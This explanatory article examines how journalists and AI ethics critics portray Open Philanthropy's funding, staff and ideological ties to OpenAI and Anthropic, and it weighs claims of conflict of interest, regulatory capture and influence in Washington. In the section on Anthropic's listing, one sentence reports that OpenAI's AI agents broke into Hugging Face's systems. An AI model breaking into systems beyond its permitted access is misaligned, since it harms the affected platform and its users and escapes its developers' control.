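# How journalists and AI ethics critics describe Open Philanthropy's ties to AI labs

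## The recorded ties between Open Philanthropy, its grantees and the AI labs

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The couple are the biggest funders of nonprofits that work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. They have also given money to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Since 2022, journalists and AI ethics researchers have described the funder, its grantees and these "frontier labs" (companies that build the most capable AI models) as one network with strong influence over AI policy. Some people inside the AI safety movement object to the same ties, often for opposite reasons. Both groups largely accept the facts below but interpret them differently.

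### The funder and its reasons

Moskovitz and Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between that foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to the treatment of farm animals, as it reported in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The name change accompanied an effort to attract other donors.

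Its founders and early staff sympathised with effective altruism (EA), which Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes as a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Many EA adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Open Philanthropy compares causes on three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional funding would help. It argues that companies at the frontier of AI benefit immediately from faster progress, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on other people, so competing companies spend too little on safety and a donor with nothing to sell can make up some of the difference.

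By that argument, the labs are a large part of the problem. Open Philanthropy still decided early on that it wanted close ties to them.

### Money

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a general support grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. In exchange, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly on its grant page that it made the grant to get the board seat, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. OpenAI had first asked about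 money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advisory role may matter more than the house and the engagement, which critics usually quote. Open Philanthropy had judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, best fitted its criteria, and it wrote that this judgement rested in large part on the views of its technical advisors. It did not name the advisors it had relied on, and it may have had others, but the page does not rule out that the two OpenAI employees helped to rate OpenAI.

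Few later grants come with a list of this kind. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017 and took down most of the old ones, partly because it thought some intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees.

A year before the grant, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded, as Politico reported in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The list of relationships on the grant page does not include this investment. Altman and Moskovitz therefore had a business connection before the grant, but Politico did not claim that the investment led to the grant, and the dates alone cannot show that it did.

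Mike Levine, then Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". The grant bought no shares, so it gave the funder no claim on OpenAI's later wealth. Calling it support for safety work is a little generous. Open Philanthropy plainly hoped to gain influence over safety, but the grant was general support for an organisation that, by the funder's own account, spent most of its effort at the time on advancing AI research.

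Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz invested in its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and became an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote. In 2023 he told Politico that his aim in investing was the same as in his nonprofit work, and that any returns would go back into philanthropy.

### People

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2023 he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, having earlier been its chief executive. He was also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother was the company's chief executive. For some time, then, he shaped how the largest funder of AI safety spent its money while members of his close family led an AI lab. By February 2025 Anthropic had hired him, ending that overlap.

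Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023. Levine replied that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. That settles the question of money, but a director owes duties to a company whether or not he owns any of it. Muehlhauser's job at Open Philanthropy was to recommend grants for work on how governments should treat companies like Anthropic.

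Jason Matheny heads RAND, a think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants, and in September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds a special class of shares that carry no economic rights but generally let it elect and remove a majority of the board. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that Matheny's seat had gone through a review for potential conflicts.

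Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026. Journalists reported that Muehlhauser and Matheny held the two Anthropic seats in autumn 2023, but those reports are not evidence of who governs the listed company three years later.

### Belief

Open Philanthropy and the labs also both believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leadership "highly value-aligned with us", citing the leaders' concern about the risks. It thought OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI widely might turn out to be dangerous, but noted that OpenAI had since moved closer to the funder's view.

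The agreement with Anthropic was stronger. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. In its prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two of its founders were interested in philanthropy before the company existed. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) writes that co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls a car journey he and Dario Amodei spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good, when both were doctoral students.

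Shared belief is the hardest of these ties to use as evidence. People who share a worry tend to meet, hire and fund one another, so one would expect common views whether or not the money changed anyone's mind. Common views also don't guarantee agreement about what to do. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, and on the day Anthropic listed, he said that Anthropic and every other frontier company "should slow down and stop racing".

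### The stake after Anthropic's listing

That statement came from a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, which Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reproduces at length. The Times also reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from a sale. Levine, now speaking for the couple, declined to name the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says the stake was reportedly worth roughly $500 million when it was transferred, and calls the recipient Moskovitz's own charity.

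The stake's value has risen sharply since then. Anthropic's valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company closed its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, some 28 times the March 2025 figure. The stake will have grown less than the company's valuation, because each new issue of shares reduces the portion that existing holders own. Trading has also been volatile, and by 28 November Nolan put the company's value closer to $1 trillion. The Times wrote that the stake would be worth "billions", and the public record does not support a more exact figure. The most recent accounts for the couple's foundation on *Good Ventures Foundation*, ProPublica's page of its tax filings, cover the year to June 2024, before the transfer.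 They list total assets of $7.94 billion, so a stake worth billions would be large even for the foundation.

Before the transfer, a rise in Anthropic's share price made Moskovitz and Tuna richer. Now the gain belongs to a nonprofit. But a charity that holds shares has a budget that depends on their price. Suppose it owns $4 billion of Anthropic stock and gives away a tenth of the stock's value each year. If the price halves, its annual giving falls from $400 million to $200 million, and some grantees lose their funding. Its staff and grantees therefore have a reason to want the lab to prosper, even though none of them owns a share. The nonprofit could end this dependence by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other assets. Because it has not been named, outsiders cannot check whether it has done so, or how much control Moskovitz and Tuna keep over the shares.

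The same problem may soon extend well beyond one stake. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, forecast that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the number to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that donors would give away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion. Ransohoff noted that the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Because it is projected from share values, it would also shrink if valuations fell. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their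 shares until spring 2027.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth. Its example is Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped to investigate OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The argument is stronger about the future than about that case, because Coefficient Giving's grants so far have come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. Berger says "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Grantees still have good reason to worry, given the history of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded work on AI risk until the exchange collapsed.

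### Conflict of interest, regulatory capture and influence network

Critics make three different charges out of these ties, and the Anthropic stake is a good place to see them come apart.

A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could give them a reason to act against their duty, whether or not it changes what they do. Moskovitz had one from 2021 until early 2025, because he was paying for AI policy work that was supposed to serve the public while he owned part of a company which that policy would affect. Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the funder, its donors or its grantees were after money. That may well be true, but a conflict of interest doesn't depend on motive. Giving the shares away was a better response, at least as far as personal profit goes.

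Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they should restrain, so anyone making the charge needs to identify a rule and explain who gains from it. In 2023 the argument was over a licensing regime, under which a company would need government permission to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with such a regime, which would entrench them. Levine replied that the burden would fall on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones whose systems were less dangerous. The ownership of Moskovitz's shares doesn't affect this dispute, because if Raji is right, a licensing law would protect Anthropic whether or not a charity held the stake.

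The broadest charge is that the funder, its grantees and the labs form an influence network that acts on policy as one body, whether or not anyone directs it. The stake is one of many ties cited in this charge, along with the board seats, the marriage and the grants that pay for think-tank researchers and congressional fellows. The charge could hold even if nobody involved stood to profit, because shared beliefs could lead them to act together. But it requires them to push policy in the same direction, and they did not always do so on licensing. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it in June 2023 on the ground that it "looks like picking winners".

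## Politico's reporting on money and staff in Washington, 2023–2024

Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, brought wide attention to the claim that Open Philanthropy, its grantees and the labs work as one network. Between October 2023 and May 2024 he wrote a series of articles about who was paying for AI advice in Washington, drawing on grant records, staff biographies, a private email, a leaked recording and interviews, several of them anonymous. In their replies, Open Philanthropy and its grantees did not deny the payments he listed, but they disagreed with his sources about what the payments did.

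### Fellows, grants and an email

The first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, came out on 13 October 2023. It mainly covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and pays their salaries, as a 1970 law allows. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

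By autumn 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's chief lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for AI developers.

Think tanks received far more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which made up almost all of its funding. RAND got $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit.

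The RAND figure may be too low. Good Ventures' grant page *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift dated October 2023, for purposes that include a policy training programme and a centre for China studies. If that gift is separate from the one in May, as the different date and purposes suggest, RAND received about $26 million that year. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the October gift, and Matheny again decided how to spend it. That autumn Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board and Matheny on the trust that helps to choose the board. One person in Anthropic's governance was recommending millions of dollars for another to allocate, which is awkward even if neither gained financially.

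Bordelon reported on an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Politico described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist. He attached a detailed plan for licensing that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was not final.

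The email shows someone at a funded institution quietly promoting a specific law to the people who would draft it. It is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy's money prompted this. Open Philanthropy made its AI grant to RAND that same month, and the plan had already reached some 40 staffers by the 19th, so it may well have been in the works before the grant arrived.

### RAND and the Biden order

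On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. Bordelon reported on 15 December that RAND had helped to write the order. Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised that article in a hostile letter to Matheny. In his summary, Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help before the signing, though a spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), Hiday defends the work, saying that RAND exists to carry out research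 and share it with policymakers.

Bordelon had also obtained audio of a RAND meeting at which employees raised concerns about its AI work. Some feared that RAND, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, had become a means of putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. Their concern is better evidence than an outside critic's suspicion because they worked there. But it doesn't prove that the money influenced RAND, since an employee can see that a colleague's views match a donor's without knowing whether the colleague held them before the donation.

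Three days later, Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, asked Bordelon whether the funder's efforts were altruistic or just industry lobbying in another form. "I don't think it's an either/or," Bordelon answered. He said even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the danger. He understood that Open Philanthropy's money often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on. But he said the money was hard to refuse and made people who doubted the focus on extinction reluctant to speak on the record.

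He also said that one easy explanation for the focus was that the companies were deliberately distracting policymakers from privacy, bias and copyright. That goes well beyond his evidence and fits poorly with his first answer, because someone who sincerely fears extinction would talk about it without a hidden reason.

On 14 December, six Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that was planning grants for AI safety research. Bordelon reported their complaints in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They said that NIST had announced no competition for the grants and that outside safety groups often failed to provide evidence for their claims. Two anonymous sources told Bordelon that RAND was one of the intended recipients. The letter did not name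 any recipients, but its footnotes listed a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review.

Bordelon's article of 30 December, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described effective altruists in Washington as a subculture with the fervour of converts. Some details, such as group houses and polyamory, have little bearing on policy. The more serious material came from over half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers, several of whom asked for anonymity because they feared losing money from funders linked to the movement. Their fear shows how much influence one donor had in a small field, but it isn't evidence that the donor punished critics, and the article gives no example of this.

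Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, made the most direct on-the-record allegation. She said that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophic risks to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from the funder, in 2016. Connell's account concerns biosecurity rather than AI, and it is her word against the centre's, but it describes money changing what researchers worked on, which grant records cannot show.

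Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, responded to the broader criticism by saying it was a mistake to treat his group's interest in catastrophic risks as a dismissal of other research. He said data on catastrophes would always be scarce because they had not happened yet, and that people should weigh the arguments because there was "genuine and important expert disagreement". This is a fair defence of funding the research, but it does not address how the debate is affected when one side has most of the grants.

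### Whether the staff had a conflict of interest

The articles imply an argument that Bordelon never sets out in full:

1. Open Philanthropy pays people who advise the government on AI.
2. Open Philanthropy and its main donor have ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
3. The people it pays favour licensing.
4. Licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.
5. So the people it pays have a conflict of interest.

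The payments and the ties to the labs are on record, but Open Philanthropy disputed that it controlled the fellows. Its spokesperson, Levine, said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation, and that even during that period the funder had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

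A description of the fellowship, last updated in August 2022, complicates these replies. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider people who shared its concern with global catastrophes and the long-run effects of technology, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This was not quite a test of belief, but it showed applicants what the funder cared about.

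Politico's evidence is weakest for its claim that the staff favour licensing. It could point to three think-tank figures: Alstott; Matheny, who recommended licensing to Congress; and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020. It had no comparable evidence about the congressional fellows. It showed that they held useful positions, but not what they advised. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan, and said the senator made his own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy.

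Raji thought licensing would have helped the labs and Levine disagreed, but each may be right about different competitors. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year and applies only to the most powerful models. A start-up building a small medical chatbot would pay nothing and gain a little on the labs, as Levine said. The labs have most reason to fear a start-up that wants to build a frontier model. If that start-up had $50 million in revenue, it would have to spend 40% of it on the licence, while a lab with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1%.

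Some supporters of licensing may have wanted this result for reasons unrelated to profit. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Bordelon that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". On that view, the added safety justifies a concentrated industry.

Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing, which counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy and the labs were pushing one agenda, since Anthropic had closer ties to the funder than any other lab did. But Clark objected that licensing meant "picking winners", and so conceded that a licence would favour some firms, which supports Raji. He made the objection in a single tweet, and Anthropic declined to discuss its policy goals with Politico on the record. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing.

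Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which their backers could gain. By that standard, the Horizon placements were a problem whatever the fellows advised. They would have been a problem even without Open Philanthropy's ties to AI labs, because it had views on AI policy and was paying the salaries of people whose job was to give senators disinterested help.

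The standard applies to many others too. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the money for six new congressional AI fellows, placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Stretton called that a conflict of interest as well. Horizon had contributed $150,000 to the same programme. Congress relies on such fellows because it employs few technical specialists. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

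David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask its source. He asked for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Disclosure is the easiest remedy to defend because it doesn't require proof that anyone gave bad advice.

Hiday said RAND had strict rules to stop funders from influencing its conclusions, and nothing Bordelon published shows that a grant changed a recommendation. But money can affect a debate without changing anyone's opinion. If ten researchers hold one view and ten hold another, and a donor pays only the first ten to move to Washington, lawmakers will mostly hear the first view, even though all ten can truthfully say that nobody told them what to think. This kind of influence fits the records well, and the grantees' assurances of independence don't rule it out.

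### Lobbying on both sides

In February 2024 Bordelon reported a shift in tactics towards lobbying. According to *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for "high-risk" systems, legal liability for severe harms and a government power to pause projects in an emergency.

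Three months later Bordelon described a much better-funded campaign on the other side. The Center for AI Safety had just begun lobbying itself, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #35* quotes his finding that IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others had been spending "tens of millions of dollars" to block strict safety rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were also involved. They urged lawmakers to worry about China instead.

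Later figures suggest how uneven direct lobbying was. Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, puts the Center for AI Policy's lobbying spending at $483,720 between late 2023 and early 2025. In one year, apparently 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million together, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, but the Center for AI Policy's total is still less than 2% of what Meta spent that year.

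Including grants changes the comparison. CSET's $97 million alone is about 16 times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying that year, although it covered several years of research, much of it on subjects other than licensing. Hanson called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of those worried about extinction. He was probably right about that small field in 2023. Open Philanthropy had funded expertise before most companies thought they needed it, and the companies then outspent its grantees on lobbying.

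The Center for AI Policy's funding trouble also matters for the network claim. Its director, Green-Lowe, later wrote that the center could not get money from "traditional donors" and would have to close within 30 days without new funding. If Open Philanthropy was one of those donors, it had declined to support one of the few groups openly lobbying for permits.

### What became of licensing and the order

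Congress did not pass a licensing law. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) says that Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026. The Biden order was a smaller success for RAND than the headlines implied, because having to report on a model is a much lighter requirement than needing permission to build it. Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

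In spring 2026, after new models alarmed officials with their hacking abilities, the Trump White House revived the idea of licensing and considered requiring government approval before companies released such systems. Encode, an AI policy group, quotes Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett comparing the process to drug approval. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks were key to persuading Trump not to sign an order in May. Trump signed one on 2 June. Sacks said it "expressly forbids" new licensing, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on the conservative site NewsBusters. So by June 2026 the supposedly dominant network had lost on licensing, the proposal at the centre of Politico's story, and the technology executives who opposed such controls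 had shown that they could reach the president directly.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Bordelon's sources had another complaint that did not depend on licensing. Raji feared that attention to extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said this could happen because Congress has little patience for technology and may act on AI only once before moving on. Hiday replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

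Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the claim on the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

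Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines may have distracted them. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

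This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about Congress. A committee that spends a morning on biological weapons can't spend the same morning on facial recognition, whereas a survey participant can rate both risks nine out of ten. The participants also read five headlines once, while Bordelon's sources described staff and experts repeating a message for months.

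At a screening on Capitol Hill in November 2023, a director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source AI models. Lieu told Bordelon afterwards that very few people were asking him to regulate biased facial recognition. That is one lawmaker's impression, but it bears on the critics' concern about whose views lawmakers hear.

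Biden's executive order, which RAND helped to draft, also covered present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, judge the distraction claim largely unsupported, partly because the order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but they are right about the order. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists discrimination and privacy among the risks the order covers, along with four kinds of harm to workers that none of the company policies it examined mentioned.

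A study of federal policy as a whole gives the critics a little more support. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents covered security, robustness and governance failures more than most social, economic and environmental harms, which is roughly the imbalance Raji feared. But the count cannot show who caused it, and federal agencies had their own reasons to care about security. The documents also contained little about the dangers of many AI systems interacting, which people worried about catastrophe would presumably have pushed if they had been setting the agenda.

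## Gebru and Torres on shared ideology as the link between funder and labs

Unlike Bordelon, who traced influence through grants and staff, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace it through beliefs. Gebru is a computer scientist who studied bias in AI at Google until late 2020, when the company forced her out, as Simonite reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they criticise. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls promoting longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism concerned with the far future, for roughly a decade before publicly breaking with it in December 2019.

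Gebru and Torres place Open Philanthropy and the labs in the same movement. They argue that the movement's ideas gave people a reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed humans at almost any mental task.

### Safety money and the race

Gebru made an early version of the case in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published in Wired on 30 November 2022, while the press was focused on Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX. She thought effective altruism's effect on AI deserved more attention, and wrote that the movement was driving the field's research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems", ironically in the name of safety.

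A donor who fears dangerous AI could speed up its development by funding a lab that promises to build it carefully, if the lab then releases something impressive and its rivals hurry to catch up. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 fits the first step, but whether it sped anything up depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. The grant equalled 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding backers had pledged in 2015. But pledged money isn't always paid, and the grant may have mattered more to a young nonprofit than that percentage suggests.

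The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues more broadly in *The AGI Mythology* that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. This is hard to accept if it refers to money, because Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. It is more plausible if it refers to timing, because donors worried about existential risk arrived years earlier.

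### Seven ideologies in one bundle

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Gebru. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that people such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to so many overlapping groups that listing them all for each person became unmanageable. Gebru says she was mainly interested in the eugenics behind the pursuit of AGI. The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the peer-reviewed online journal First Monday.

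The letters stand for seven ideologies, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* defines roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism: people can and should use technology to become "posthuman", with longer lives and greater abilities.
- Extropianism: intelligence and life should expand without limit, guided by free markets more than by governments.
- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will surpass humans and bring an abrupt break in history.
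- Cosmism, in its modern form: sentient AIs and uploaded human minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, a project that grew up around the blog LessWrong and led many members to work on AI.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good.
- Longtermism: improving the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today, because so many people could live in it.

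*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's case for treating these ideologies as one bundle, which begins with their descent from eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. On this account, the transhumanists of the 1990s kept the goal of improving humanity but replaced state control over reproduction with technologies that individuals could choose.

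Several of the groups also have people in common. Bostrom was active among the Extropians, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded LessWrong and the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Gebru and Torres also find a common view of the future, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ. They cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people. It subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added them only for an IQ above 120. It gave the highest values to people working on AI and low values to people working on poverty or climate.

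Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres name eight current or former billionaires who hold these ideologies or share their vision of the future, including Dustin Moskovitz, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Bankman-Fried. Together, the eight men have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Because that figure combines their very different projects, it doesn't show how much Moskovitz contributed.

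### Where Open Philanthropy appears

Open Philanthropy plays a fairly small part in Gebru and Torres's account of the labs' funding. According to Globaia, they trace DeepMind's early funding to Musk, Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with no role for Open Philanthropy. For OpenAI, they cite the founders' pledges and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. For Anthropic, they cite $704 million raised within about a year, most of it from funders they associate with the bundle, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's companies.

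Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of that, or 71%. Even if Moskovitz had provided all of Anthropic's $124 million first round, his share would have been 18%. Bankman-Fried, the donor who did most to launch Anthropic, had no formal connection to Open Philanthropy, and the financial records don't link them. Treating the two as one source of money therefore depends on the claim that they shared an ideology.

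Moskovitz also appears as one of MIRI's top contributors, and Open Philanthropy as the source of $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director advises Musk's company xAI. Globaia mistakenly lists that grant under xAI. The money went to a nonprofit, and its director's advisory role doesn't mean the grant funded xAI.

### Common ancestry and common purpose

This history supports a conclusion about Open Philanthropy only if the seven ideologies share a purpose, that purpose motivates the labs, and it also explains the funder's grants.

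A movement's intellectual origins are poor evidence of what its members want today. Galton's followers also shaped modern statistics, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of readings on the paper, links to an article on that history. Yet nobody infers that a statistician who counts malaria deaths today supports eugenics. Eugenic origins are a reason to check whether old attitudes survive, and the IQ scoring system suggests that some did in one organisation, but those origins are not evidence of what Open Philanthropy values.

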